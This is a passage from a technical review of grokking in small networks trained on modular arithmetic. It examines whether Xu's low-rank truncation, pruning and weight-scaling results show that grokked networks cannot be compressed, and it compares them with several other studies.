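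The accuracy count and the output count can be very different for the same network, because accuracy depends only on which output is largest. If the correct output is largest by a wide margin, truncation can change the outputs considerably without changing which one is largest.

Suppose a network has three outputs and the first is correct. The table shows its outputs for one question, early and late in training, with and without the smallest rank-one piece of a weight matrix.

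| | All pieces | Without the smallest piece | Margin before truncation | Change in outputs | Answer after truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.40, 0.36, 0.24 | 0.35, 0.41, 0.24 | 0.04 | 12% | Wrong |
| Late | 0.90, 0.10, 0.00 | 0.82, 0.18, 0.00 | 0.80 | 12% | Right |

The smallest piece contributes 12% of the outputs both early and later in training. This is above the 10% limit, so the output count includes the piece both times. The accuracy count includes it only early in training, so that count falls even though the network depends on the piece as much as before.

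This is what happened in the MLP trained on squared error.

| Step | Median margin | Accuracy count | Output count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 0.025 | 119 | 122 |
| 20,000 | 0.470 | 65 | 122 |
| 100,000 | 0.611 | 89 | 127 |

Much of the drop in the accuracy count came after the network had grokked. The count was still 110 at step 12,500, when test accuracy was about 96%, and fell to 65 by step 20,000. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that the transformer really does become more compact, since both of its counts are low, while the MLP only appears to.

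The accuracy count is better for finding a smaller network that still gives the right answers. The output count is better for finding out whether the network's function has come to depend on fewer directions, but it is strict, because it treats all changes in the outputs alike, including changes among wrong answers that could never score highest. Mehendale and Chopra also tried a criterion in between, which keeps the margins within 10%. By that criterion, the number of directions the MLP needed fell from 124 at step 11,000 to 113 at step 20,000, then rose to 121 at the end.

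Xu judges truncation by accuracy, which is a more lenient test than the output count, so switching to the output count would probably make Xu's networks look even less compressible. But the size of the margin could still affect how many directions they need. Xu stopped training soon after the last task grokked and doesn't report margins. The cross-entropy MLPs, which share Xu's loss, needed 92 to 99 directions for 99% of their accuracy just after grokking, and only 48 to 51 at the end of training. Xu estimates that accuracy starts to recover at 80 to 100 directions, which is similar to the MLPs' count just after grokking, and further training might lower that number.

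### Why the count changes after grokking

More training doesn't always lower the accuracy count. In the squared-error MLP, the count rose again after step 20,000, although the full network's accuracy stayed at 100%. Mehendale and Chopra truncated W₁ to its 65 largest pieces at four points in training.

| Step | Accuracy with 65 directions | Accuracy count | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 99.1% | 65 | 114 |
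| 30,000 | 97.7% | 69 | 111 |
| 50,000 | 84.5% | 82 | 107 |
| 100,000 | 57.7% | 89 | 104 |

The effective rank falls because the largest pieces grow while the smaller ones stay about the same size. The largest singular value roughly doubles, from 112 to 218, and the 65 largest pieces together grow by half. The fall in effective rank therefore doesn't mean that the network is becoming easier to truncate.

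Discarding the small pieces causes a larger error as the large ones grow, because the hidden units square their inputs. Suppose a unit receives 3 from the pieces that truncation keeps and 0.5 from those it discards. Truncation changes the unit's output from 3.5² = 12.25 to 3² = 9, an error of 3.25. If the kept part grows to 4.5, the output changes from 25 to 20.25, so the error rises to 4.75 although the discarded part hasn't changed. In the trained networks, the change in the outputs caused by truncation roughly doubled between steps 20,000 and 100,000, while the margin grew by only 30%.

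Storing 65 pieces of W₁ takes 20,930 numbers, 16% fewer than the original matrix. Above 77 pieces, the truncated version is larger than the original. Truncation therefore saves a little space at step 20,000 but none at step 100,000.

The late growth depends on ε, a constant in AdamW's update that has nothing to do with modular addition. By step 20,000 the gradients are so small that ε is larger than √v for most weights. The update is then close to η · m / ε, which amounts to ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000. Mehendale and Chopra continued three networks from step 20,000 to step 100,000 with different values of ε. Their final accuracy counts averaged 65 at ε = 10⁻⁶, 70 at 10⁻⁷, 89 at 10⁻⁸ and 98 at 10⁻⁹. All the networks still had perfect test accuracy. Weight decay also limits the growth. The accuracy count ended at 95 without it and at 63 with λ = 0.1.

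Very long training can undo generalisation. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 well past the usual stopping point. Test accuracy fell from 97% to an average of 68%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They describe this as a collapse to chance, although chance is about 1%. In the network they examined most closely, test accuracy fell to 60%, and the share of the embedding's energy in its three main frequencies fell from 89% to 12%. They didn't truncate this network, but an embedding spread over so many frequencies should need many more directions. In their experiments with handwritten digits, a small amount of weight decay nearly prevented the collapse.

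### What three tasks should need

Xu's networks learn three tasks, so they should need more directions than a network that only adds. In the transformers that other groups have examined, addition uses four or five frequencies. If each of Xu's tasks uses the same number, and each frequency takes two directions, one task needs 8 to 10 directions and three tasks need 24 to 30.

This assumes that the tasks can't share waves. Multiplication uses waves over the numbers' exponents, or discrete logarithms. These look almost random when one lists the numbers in their usual order, and their correlation with the waves for addition never exceeds about 0.2. Gromov's solution for x² + y² uses a third kind, waves in the squares of the numbers. Xu's measurements also suggest that the tasks are mostly separate. The main gradient directions for different tasks overlap by only 0.06 to 0.12, where 1 means they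 coincide.

There are several reasons why the real number could be higher:

- Nguyen found between four and seven frequencies for multiplication across ten different moduli. Seven frequencies for every task would take 42 directions.
- Zero has no discrete logarithm, so multiplication may need an extra direction for it.
- The transformers of Mehendale and Chopra needed 11 to 17 directions per matrix to preserve their outputs at the onset of grokking. For three tasks, that would be 33 to 51.
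- Their transformers combine a and b at a separate equals sign, but Xu's have only the two numbers as input. If a stays in place and attention brings b to it in different directions, some matrices could need four directions per frequency, as the MLP does. That would make 48 to 60 for three tasks.

Even these higher estimates are below 64, the rank at which most of Xu's networks lost more than half of their accuracy, and well below the 80 to 100 at which Xu sees accuracy begin to recover. The gap is larger for networks with two tasks. These should need only 16 to 20 directions by the basic estimate, but in Xu's earlier test, apparently on such a network, accuracy was at chance with 64 directions.

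The number of tasks therefore doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. The initial weights that truncation brings back could account for the missing directions, and so could small margins soon after grokking. Xu's networks may also use many more frequencies than the estimate assumes, as the MLP does. Counting the frequencies in their final embeddings, with the numbers in the right order for each task, would test this directly without further training.

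## Pruning small weights and pruning whole neurons

Xu's networks failed under pruning as well as truncation. Their accuracy fell to chance when Xu kept only the largest half of the entries in the weight change, although those entries held 99.3% of its energy. Xu takes this as further evidence that a grokked network has no spare capacity. But other researchers have removed most of the neurons from grokked networks, in one case more than 99%, with little loss of accuracy.

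### What a pruned weight becomes

Xu pruned the weight change, so each pruned weight went back to its random initial value, not to zero. Pruning the change and pruning the weights themselves can also pick opposite weights.

| Weight | Initial | Final | Change | After pruning the change | After pruning the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused after training | 0.50 | 0.02 | −0.48 | 0.02 | 0 |
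| Used after training | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Ordinary pruning removes the weight that the network no longer uses. Pruning the change keeps that weight, because it changed a lot, and resets the other weight.

Weight decay had erased almost all of the initial weights by the time Xu's networks grokked, so the change in an unused weight is roughly minus its initial value. Many of the largest entries in the weight change may only cancel initial weights, so the share of entries that Xu had to keep doesn't measure how many weights the solution uses.

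Still, the initial weights explain this failure less well than they explain the failure at rank 64. Pruning the weight change resets only weights that ended up close to their initial values, so it restores little of the random initialization. Together, the resets move the network by only 8% of the length of the weight change.

Some matrices may have been disturbed by more than that 8%, because Xu describes a single threshold for the whole network. If all the entries followed one bell curve, the smaller half would hold about 7% of the energy, ten times the 0.7% that Xu measured. Some entries must therefore be far larger than the rest, perhaps because the matrices differ in scale. For example, the embedding holds about 4% of the weights in a two-task network. If its entries had changed 16 times as much as the others, the smaller half would hold the measured 0.7%. Nearly all the resets would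 then fall outside the embedding, and they would move the other matrices by about 29% of their own change. This is only one possibility, since Xu doesn't report the sizes matrix by matrix. Ranking the entries within each matrix would rule it out.

### Why waves are hard to prune

The form of the solution to modular addition is also poorly suited to pruning individual entries. A single wave over the residues 0 to 96 has only one frequency, but all 97 of its entries are nonzero.

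Setting the smaller half of these entries to zero does three things:

- It removes about 18% of the wave's energy.
- It shrinks the original wave to about 82% of its amplitude.
- It adds false harmonics, which are waves at multiples of the original frequency, because the curve now jumps to zero and back. The largest has three times the original frequency and 32% of the original amplitude.

Low-rank truncation to one piece would leave this wave unchanged, and so would pruning frequencies instead of entries. Whether a solution looks sparse depends on the basis, the set of coordinates used to describe it. A network can use very few frequencies and still use all of its weights.

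The example overstates the damage to a real embedding. Each entry of a real embedding is a sum of several waves, so the entries are distributed more like a bell curve, and the smaller half of them holds closer to 7% of the energy than 18%. The mismatch between waves and entries makes pruning inefficient, but it doesn't by itself imply that accuracy will fall to chance.

Ordinary pruning has in fact worked much better than that on networks that add. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, trained MLPs with 512 hidden neurons on addition modulo 113. By multiplying the initial weights by a constant, they could make a network either grok or learn steadily, with test accuracy rising soon after training accuracy. They then set the smallest weights in each layer to zero, ranking them layer by layer to allow for differences in scale. Their measure of compressibility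 is

c = 1 / (1 − A),

where A is the area under the curve of test accuracy against the fraction of weights removed. A network that stayed perfect until 80% of its weights were gone, and then got everything wrong, would have A = 0.8 and c = 5.

Both kinds of network used the same waves, but some of the steadily trained ones were far easier to prune. The best result came with weight decay ten times as strong as in the main experiments. Removing 95% of the weights reduced accuracy by only 5%, and c was about 25. According to the abstract, this is five times the compression achieved in grokking, which would give grokked networks a c of about 5. In the main text, however, the comparison is with the best network at the weaker weight decay, so c for grokked networks may be lower.

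The changes in compressibility during training fit the argument about waves. In the grokked networks, c peaked at 67% above its final level just after test accuracy rose, then declined as the neurons' weights became purer waves. In the most compressible networks, the wave structure had almost disappeared. Clean waves help low-rank truncation, but here they seem to have made pruning harder. However, the advantage of steady training vanished when Manning-Coe and colleagues raised the number of examples per training step from 64 to 200.

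### Removing whole neurons

Removing a neuron deletes all its incoming and outgoing weights together, and leaves the waves in the other neurons intact.

The most extreme result comes from sparse parity, a task without waves. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained networks on it in *A Tale of Two Circuits*. Each input is a list of 40 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of three of them. The network has to learn from 1,000 examples which three matter. It had 1,000 hidden neurons, and Merrill and colleagues removed those with the smallest incoming weights first. They counted how many neurons had to remain to keep the network's predictions on a given set of inputs the same.

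The number of surviving neurons fell by orders of magnitude as the network grokked. In five runs, the final counts were 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8. Three numbers that are each 1 or −1 have eight possible combinations, so a network can solve the task with one neuron for each combination. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a solution with six neurons. The surviving neurons had started to grow rapidly shortly before the transition, while the others slowly shrank.

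Parity is well suited to this kind of pruning because a single neuron can detect one combination of the three numbers. Modular addition should need more neurons, since several must combine at each frequency to cancel the unwanted waves. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) measured how many more in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. They trained MLPs with two hidden layers, and a transformer with an unusually wide MLP block, on addition modulo 31. They then removed neurons from the first hidden layer of the MLPs, or from the transformer's MLP block, without retraining.

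They removed neurons in two different orders. The first order starts with the neurons that have the smallest outgoing weights. The second, greedy pruning, tests every remaining neuron at each step and picks the one for which removing it raises the training error least. The table shows how many neurons were needed for 95% test accuracy, averaged over five seeds.

| Network | Neurons before pruning | Kept, smallest removed first | Kept, greedy pruning |
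|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, Adam with L2 | 256 | 88 | 70 |
| MLP, AdamW | 256 | 142 | 77 |
| MLP, Adam with L2 | 2,048 | 143 | 73 |
| MLP, Adam with L2, equalised | 2,048 | 1,692 | 171 |
| Transformer | 4,096 | 258 | 140 |

Giving an MLP eight times as many neurons raises the number it needs after greedy pruning only from 70 to 73. Nearly all the added neurons are therefore unnecessary, at least for getting the answers right.

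The training method affects how easy it is to find the spare neurons. "Adam with L2" adds the weight decay to the gradient before Adam rescales it. A neuron with a weak gradient then shrinks at almost full speed, and about a third of the 256 neurons end up with hardly any influence. Removing the smallest neurons works well on such a network. AdamW, which Xu used, applies the decay separately and leaves the neurons more equal in size. Removing the smallest first then works less well, leaving 142 neurons, almost twice as many as greedy pruning does.

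In the "equalised" networks, Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients so that they were equally strong for every neuron in the layer. The networks learned the same algorithm, but their neurons ended up almost identical in size. Pruning the smallest neurons first removed only 356 before accuracy fell below 95%, while greedy pruning removed 1,877 from the same networks. Magnitude pruning can therefore fail simply because size is a poor guide to which parts are spare. Xu chose the entries to prune by size alone, so the same objection applies to Xu's conclusion.

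The transformer is closer to Xu's networks than the MLPs are, and like Xu's networks it has normalisation layers. It kept 95% accuracy with 94% of its MLP neurons removed, even in the simpler order of removal. But greedy pruning changed its outputs a good deal. The waves in a + b − c accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores before pruning and 44% afterwards. As with low-rank truncation, preserving the answers takes fewer parts than preserving the outputs. Staying within one percentage point of the original accuracy took 364 neurons instead of 140. The modulus is also smaller than Xu's, and Sager and colleagues did not prune the embedding or the attention matrices.

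A network with spare neurons can still be fragile if it loses the wrong ones. In the smaller MLP trained with L2, accuracy fell below 50% after Sager and colleagues removed 23 of the 256 neurons, each time choosing the one whose removal would do the most harm.

### Pruning neurons that memorise

One can also choose which neurons to prune by what they compute. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained MLPs on half of all the pairs in addition modulo 97, with 35% of the training labels randomised. Without regularisation, the networks learned the random labels and still answered nearly all the test pairs correctly, so they must have both memorised and generalised.

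To tell the two apart, Doshi and colleagues measured how periodic each neuron's weights are with the inverse participation ratio,

IPR = Σ|w(f)|⁴ / (Σ|w(f)|²)²,

where w(f) is the strength of frequency f in a list of weights. They averaged it over the neuron's weights for a, for b and for the outputs. A pure wave scores 1/2, because the calculation counts its frequency twice, once as f and once as −f. Unstructured weights score about 0.02 to 0.03, according to Mehendale and Chopra.

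The neurons fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. When Doshi and colleagues removed neurons starting with the least periodic, accuracy on the randomly labelled examples dropped while test accuracy stayed high. When they started with the most periodic, test accuracy dropped but the network still fit the random labels. The rule and the memorised answers were therefore largely in separate neurons.

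These networks had to memorise because no rule explains random labels. With correct labels and weight decay, there may be few memorising neurons left to remove. In the same experiments, strong enough weight decay almost eliminated them during training. A network that has only just grokked could still have some, and Xu's may have been at that stage.

### Masks that speed up grokking

Pruning can also show which connections a network needs to learn the task. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large random network contains a small subnetwork that can learn well by itself. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, looked for such subnetworks in MLPs that add modulo 67, using four steps:

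1. Train the network until it generalises.
2. Mark the weights smallest in absolute value, 60% of them by default.
3. Set the marked weights to zero and return all the others to their initial values.
4. Train again, with the marked weights fixed at zero.

This is almost the reverse of Xu's test, which keeps the surviving weights at their trained values and resets the pruned ones to their initial values.

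In the retrained subnetworks, test accuracy rose almost together with training accuracy, so they hardly grokked. The delay was shortest with 70% of the weights removed, but with 90% removed the networks failed to generalise. Masks taken before the original network had generalised, at about step 25,000, gave subnetworks that didn't fully generalise. Generalisation didn't speed up when other pruning methods removed as many weights, or when full networks started with equally small weights.

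Minegishi and colleagues also took a network that had memorised its training data and searched for connections to remove, without changing the remaining weights. The pruned network generalised. In this case, the memorising network's weights already contained the generalising solution, and the other connections were interfering with it.

The retraining experiments show that 30% of the connections are enough to hold a solution. They don't show that a grokked network still works immediately after losing 70% of its weights, because the remaining weights were retrained. The result is evidence against the idea that modular addition needs every weight, but not against Xu's narrower claim that a finished network can't lose weights without retraining.

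### Rounding, and tests on the same network

Much less evidence exists on quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. DeMoss and colleagues used rounding in their compression method but didn't check test accuracy. Rounding would be a good test of Xu's claim that small changes to the weights make the network fail. If the weights follow a bell curve, rounding them to 32 evenly spaced values, which takes five bits per weight, moves the weight vector by about 7% of its length. This is close to the 8% shift in Xu's pruning test, so if any shift of that size makes a network fail, rounding to five bits should too.

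The clearest failure came from Xu's method, which resets the weights that changed least to their initial values. Removing neurons has worked on parity and modular addition. Setting small weights to zero has worked on some networks that add, though the best results there come from steady training. None of these studies tried both Xu's method and an ordinary pruning method on the same network, so differences in architecture, task and training could explain some of the contrast.

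Using Xu's saved networks, one could set the smallest half of the final weights in each matrix to zero and, in a separate test, return the half that changed least during training to their initial values. If only the second test ruined the answers, the problem would lie in pruning the changes. Greedily removing neurons from the 256 in each feed-forward block would then show whether the network has neurons it doesn't need that neither method finds.

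These studies also did not compare neuron pruning with low-rank truncation on the same network. Mehendale and Chopra found that the activity of their transformer's 512 neurons fits into about 17 directions. If the fit were exact, 17 well-chosen neurons would determine the activity of all the others, and one could remove the rest after adjusting the outgoing weights of those 17. Because the fit is approximate, the number of neurons needed is probably higher, but one could measure it without retraining the network.

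## Scaling all the weights up or down

Xu's scaling test multiplies the whole weight change by 0.95 or 1.05, and accuracy falls to chance in both cases. Xu concludes that a grokked solution occupies "an extremely precise point in parameter space". This is the most surprising of the compression results, because in some networks that grok, shrinking every weight by 5% can't change any answer.

### A network that scaling cannot harm

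The network without attention that Mehendale and Chopra trained has two weight matrices and no biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its sums. Leaving out fixed factors, its outputs for an input x are

f(x) = W₂(W₁x)²,

where each hidden unit squares its own number. Suppose we multiply all the weights by a positive constant c.

1. Each hidden unit receives c times as much as before.
2. Squaring turns this into a factor of c².
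3. The second matrix contributes another c, so every output is c³ times its old value.

With c = 0.95, every output shrinks to 86% of its size. If the right answer scored 0.73 and the runner-up 0.12, typical values at the end of training, they now score 0.63 and 0.10. The order of the outputs stays the same for any positive c, so accuracy can't change at all. Mehendale and Chopra checked a consequence of this cubic rule on their trained networks, and it held to every digit they printed. (The output count would reject this harmless change, since the outputs move by 14%.)

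Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, use the general form of the rule,

f(cθ) = c^L · f(θ),

which they call positive homogeneity of degree L. It also holds for bias-free networks of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. For these, L is the number of layers.

### What changes in a transformer

A transformer doesn't follow this rule exactly. Its attention scores are computed from queries and keys, which both depend on the embedding. Without normalisation, each score is a product involving four scaled matrices, counting the embedding twice, so scaling multiplies it by c⁴, a 19% reduction at c = 0.95. A softmax turns the scores into shares of attention. If one number's score is 2 higher than the other's, scaling reduces its share from 88% to 84%.

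Each layer also adds its result to its input. Scaling the weights by c shrinks the embedding by c, but it shrinks attention's output by c³, because that output has passed through three scaled matrices. At c = 0.95, attention's output therefore loses about 10% relative to the embedding. Biases cause a similar mismatch. Suppose a unit in the second layer receives 2 from its weights and −1.9 from its bias, which leaves 0.1. At c = 0.95, the contribution from the weights shrinks twice, to 1.805, while the bias shrinks only once, to −1.805, so the two cancel and the unit switches off.

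Such close balances should be rare in a trained network, and a network with wide margins should give the same answers after changes of this size. Prieto and colleagues also point out that the last layer is still homogeneous in all the networks they studied, so scaling that layer alone never changes an answer.

LayerNorm undoes much of the effect of rescaling because it gives each list of numbers a standard spread, which removes any factor common to the whole list. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* defines a matrix W as **scale-invariant** if f(x; αW) = f(x; W) for every positive α. For example, normalising the queries and keys makes the matrices that produce them exactly scale-invariant.

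Xu's transformers have a LayerNorm before every attention and MLP block and another before the heads. If we scale only their matrices, the attention scores shrink by 10% instead of 19%, and each block's contribution shrinks by 5% relative to the embedding. The invariance is still only approximate, because the small network uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that isn't homogeneous, and appears to have biases. Its reported count of 315,427 weights matches exactly if all its layers have the usual ones. But these departures from invariance are unlikely to reduce near-perfect accuracy to guessing.

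### The scaling test mixes in the random start

Xu didn't scale the final weights, however. The test scales the weight change and adds it to the initial weights, which gives

θ(initial) + s · Δθ = s · θ(final) + (1 − s) · θ(initial).

At s = 0.95, the result is 95% of the final weights plus 5% of the random initial weights. At s = 1.05, it is 105% of the final weights minus 5% of the initial ones. The test therefore rescales the final weights, which is nearly harmless, and adds a small amount of noise.

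Both values of s fail equally, which suggests that the rescaling isn't the cause. Scaling up normally widens the margins and scaling down narrows them, so we would expect s = 1.05 to do less harm. But adding random weights has nearly the same effect as subtracting them. Scale invariance doesn't protect against random weights either, because they change a matrix's direction as well as its size.

The noise does more harm when the initial weights are larger. If they are r times as large as the final ones, the noise at s = 0.95 amounts to 5.3% · r of the scaled weights. Judging by the noise test on the weights of Mehendale and Chopra's network without attention, accuracy would fall only to 71% at r = 5.7, and to 5% at r = 17.

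That test used one network, but Mehendale and Chopra also added noise to the hidden units of all 15 networks. They restricted the noise either to the directions kept under the accuracy count or to the remaining directions.

| Noise, relative to the units' activity | Accuracy, noise in the kept directions | Accuracy, noise in the others |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.97% | 99.95% |
| 30% | 92% | 71% |
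| 100% | 10% | 7% |

A 10% disturbance hardly affects these networks. If Xu's initial and final weights were about equally large, and Xu's transformers were as robust, mixing 5% of the initial weights into the final ones would do no visible damage.

### Small errors that do more harm than large ones

Xu's own reconstructions also show that a grokked network can still work with errors larger than 5%. Trajectory reconstruction leaves out part of the weight change, and the length of the error relative to Δθ is the square root of the missing share of energy. At λ = 1, the two-task networks pass 90% accuracy on both tasks with 0.1–0.3% of the energy missing, an error of 3–5.5%. The table gives the figures for the three-task network at λ = 1 and seed 42.

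| What is done to Δθ | Length of the error | Accuracy over the three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt from 1 direction | 29% | 20–48% |
| Rebuilt from 2 directions | 20% | 6–8% |
| Rebuilt from 3 directions | 14% | 74–95% |
| Rebuilt from 5 directions | 8% | 97–100% |

Rescaling that changes the weights by exactly 5% leaves accuracy at about 1%. The comparison with Xu's energy shares is imperfect because they describe the whole training path, so the error in the final weights may differ somewhat. Even so, the claim that any 5% perturbation destroys the solution can't be right if errors of about 8% leave it almost intact.

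The direction of an error must therefore matter more than its length. The table alone shows this, since the network rebuilt from two directions is closer to the final weights than the one rebuilt from a single direction, but performs much worse.

The two methods also make errors in different directions. Keeping the leading trajectory directions probably cancels the initial weights almost completely, so the error falls on details of the learned weights. The scaling error lies along Δθ and leaves 5% of the initial weights in place. This difference explains the contrast only if 5% of the initial weights is enough to ruin the network.

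It could be enough if most of the initial weights' energy is in the embedding. Xu doesn't report the initial values, but the number of weights matches the standard transformer layers in the PyTorch software library. By default, PyTorch initializes embedding entries with a spread of 1 and those of the other matrices with a spread of about 0.04 to 0.06. The embedding would then have about 94% of a two-task network's initial energy, though it has only 4% of the weights.

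Xu's pruning test supports this guess but doesn't prove it. With PyTorch's defaults, the smaller half of the initial weights holds about 0.7% of their energy. Xu found the same share in the smaller half of the weight change, which should be mostly the initial weights with the sign reversed. Other combinations of sizes could give the same figure.

If the guess is right, scaling by 0.95 adds noise with a spread of 0.05 to every entry of the embedding. That noise would be almost as large as the learned embedding if weight decay had reduced the embedding's spread to 0.06, but harmless if the spread were 0.5. The failure should therefore be less severe with weaker weight decay, which leaves the learned weights larger.

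The result also needs replication, since Xu gives accuracies for only two values of s. Testing values such as 0.999, 0.99 and 0.98 on several networks would show whether accuracy falls gradually, as it should if noise is the cause. A drop to chance at 0.999 would suggest a mistake in the test. Measuring the size of each matrix's initial and final weights would show how strong the noise is.

### The size of the weights during training

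Early work on grokking emphasised the overall size of the weights. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark proposed that networks generalise when their weight norm, the square root of the sum of their squared weights, lies in a narrow "Goldilocks zone". This claim concerns which solutions training reaches, and it doesn't imply that rescaling a trained network would break the network.

Prieto and colleagues later found that networks can grok without their weight norm falling. They replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, which avoids rounding errors at large scores. The networks then grokked without weight decay while their weight norms rose substantially.

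Prieto and colleagues also explain why networks scale up their weights. Once a network fits its training data, it can lower the cross-entropy loss by scaling up all its output scores, called logits, by the same factor. For example, if the right answer has a logit of 2 and the only other answer has a logit of 0, the right answer has a probability of 88%. Doubling the logits raises this to 98% without changing the network's answer. In a homogeneous network, growing the weights along their current direction scales up the logits in this way. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorisation, training moves the weights largely in this direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers, where 1 means the same direction.

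To test whether this growth delays generalisation, they removed the part of the gradient g that lies along the weights:

g⊥ = g − [(θ · g) / (θ · θ)] · θ.

Networks trained with g⊥ generalised without the usual delay, and one reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. Growth along the weights' own direction evidently contributes little to learning the rule.

With weight decay, the growth eventually stops. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, calculated where, by setting AdamW's update to zero:

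g / (|g| + ε) + λθ = 0.

After memorisation, the gradient shrinks in proportion to e^(−m), where m is the right answer's lead over all the wrong answers combined. When the gradient is much smaller than ε, the equation gives |g| ≈ ελ|θ|, so m settles near ln(1/ε), which is 18.4 for the usual ε of 10⁻⁸. The measured value was 17.9 in transformers without LayerNorm that learned addition modulo 31. For ε = 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁶, the measured values were 27.4 and 36.8, close to the predicted 27.6 and 36.8.

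So ε largely determines the final scale of the logits, rather than the arithmetic. It would be surprising if the solution needed that scale to be right to within 5%, since cutting every logit by 15% would still leave the right answer's logit about 15 above the others. But this calculation is for training pairs, and Xu's networks may not have trained long enough to reach such margins on test pairs.

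Barron and colleagues got these results after correcting a rounding error in the standard loss. With the uncorrected loss in 32-bit arithmetic, the gradient for the right answer vanishes once m passes about 16.6, and the loss then spikes repeatedly during training. Final test accuracy averaged 94% instead of 100%. A network saved during a spike could be unusually fragile, which is another reason to repeat Xu's test on several checkpoints.

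Weights can also grow a lot after grokking without any loss of accuracy. In Mehendale and Chopra's network without attention, both matrices grew by about 44% between steps 20,000 and 100,000. Scaling alone would have tripled the outputs, but the typical output for the right answer rose only from 0.60 to 0.73, so the weights must have changed direction as well as size.

### What weight decay does when size has no effect

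If a matrix is exactly scale-invariant, weight decay doesn't directly change what the matrix computes. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* shows this by writing the matrix as W = ρΘ, where ρ is its length and Θ its direction. Rescaling W doesn't change the loss, so the loss gradient is always perpendicular to W. Weight decay acts along W, so it shrinks ρ without changing Θ. After memorisation, when the gradient has almost vanished, weight decay can no longer simplify the solution. When trained on 40% of the pairs, a transformer with ordinary weight decay was below 50% test accuracy after 3,000 steps, while one with the paper's low-rank penalty had passed 95%.

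The argument assumes very small training steps and exact invariance to rescaling. In practice, as Barron and colleagues note, a step of a given length changes the direction of the weight vector more when the weights are small. Xu's LayerNorm transformers grokked only with weight decay, so weight decay clearly had an effect there.

Where the size of the weights does affect the outputs, weight decay can also change how many directions a solution is spread across. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) argues that after grokking, weight decay pushes a network towards the smallest weights that still give the required margin. If several directions can contribute to the margin, spreading it across them takes the least energy, meaning the sum of their squared strengths. For example, one direction of strength 4 has an energy of 16, while four directions of strength 1 give the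 same total strength with an energy of 4. This could be why stronger weight decay raised the number of directions that Mehendale and Chopra's cross-entropy MLP needs. But spreading a solution out doesn't make it more sensitive to rescaling, because multiplying every direction by 0.95 lowers the total strength from 4 to 3.8 in either case.

### Scaling the final weights themselves

The deciding test is to multiply the final weights by a constant c, without using the initial weights. In Mehendale and Chopra's network without attention, accuracy must stay exactly the same for every positive c. In Xu's transformers, accuracy should barely change at c = 0.95 and c = 1.05 if the argument above is right. If it fell to chance, Xu would be right that the solution depends on a precise weight size, and the small changes in attention and in the balance between layers would matter far more than they seem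 to. It would be best to scale the matrices alone first, and then to scale the biases and LayerNorm's learned parameters as well.

A second test would keep the final weights at full size and add or subtract 5% of the random initial weights, first everywhere and then only in the embedding. If this ruined the answers but scaling did not, the initial weights would be the cause. If neither change ruined them, Xu's result would probably come from a fault in the original test, because Xu's operation combines the two changes. Both tests need only the initial and final weights, which Xu already used, so they require no further training.

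## What the results say about redundancy in overparameterised networks

A network with more weights than its task needs can be redundant in at least four ways, and each experiment on grokking tests only one or two of them. Xu nevertheless concludes from the truncation, pruning and scaling tests that grokked networks have no redundancy.

| Kind of redundancy | Meaning | Experiments that test it |
|---|---|---|
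| Unused directions | The finished weights contain directions that the answers don't depend on | Truncating or pruning a trained network |
| Spare copies | Several parts do the same job, so the network can lose some of them | Removing frequencies or neurons |
| Equivalent settings | Many different sets of weights compute the same function | Comparing networks from different seeds, or changing the weights slightly |
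| Alternative routes | Training can reach a general solution in more than one way | Restricting the weights or the gradient during training |

A network can have one kind of redundancy without another. For example, it may end up with unused directions that it needed while it was learning.

### Limiting the rank during training

Mehendale and Chopra found many unused directions in their grokked transformers, whose embedding works with about 8. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, also found unused directions in a recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a list of 256 numbers at each step. When the network was trained on addition modulo 113, its embedding and unembedding each needed 12 directions for perfect accuracy. The matrix that carries the list from one step to the next needed 32 of 256.

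If most directions are unused at the end of training, it might be possible to leave them out from the start. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by writing a weight matrix as a product W = AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, so the rank of W can't exceed r during training. They limited the MLP input matrix and the embedding in separate runs, with five seeds for each value of r. The table gives the number of runs that grokked and their average onset.

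| Form of the matrix | MLP input matrix | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matrix | 5 of 5, step 10,500 | 5 of 5, step 10,500 |
| Product, no rank limit | 5 of 5, step 14,100 | 5 of 5, step 18,050 |
| Product, rank 32 | 5 of 5, step 14,350 | 1 of 5, step 15,750 |
| Product, rank 24 | 4 of 5, step 16,312 | 4 of 5, step 16,312 |
| Product, rank 16 | 3 of 5, step 16,417 | 0 of 5 |
| Product, rank 8 | 1 of 5, step 12,500 | 0 of 5 |

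When the embedding's rank was limited to between 8 and 32, 15 of 20 runs failed to grok, although the finished embedding needs only about 8 directions. The evidence is strongest for limits of 8 and 16, where all ten runs failed and final test accuracy averaged 12–14%. It is weaker for 24 and 32, where half of the ten runs grokked. Rank 24 did better than rank 32, but with five seeds each, that could easily be luck. Training also stopped at step 25,000, so a run that needed somewhat longer to grok than the product with no rank limit would count as a failure.

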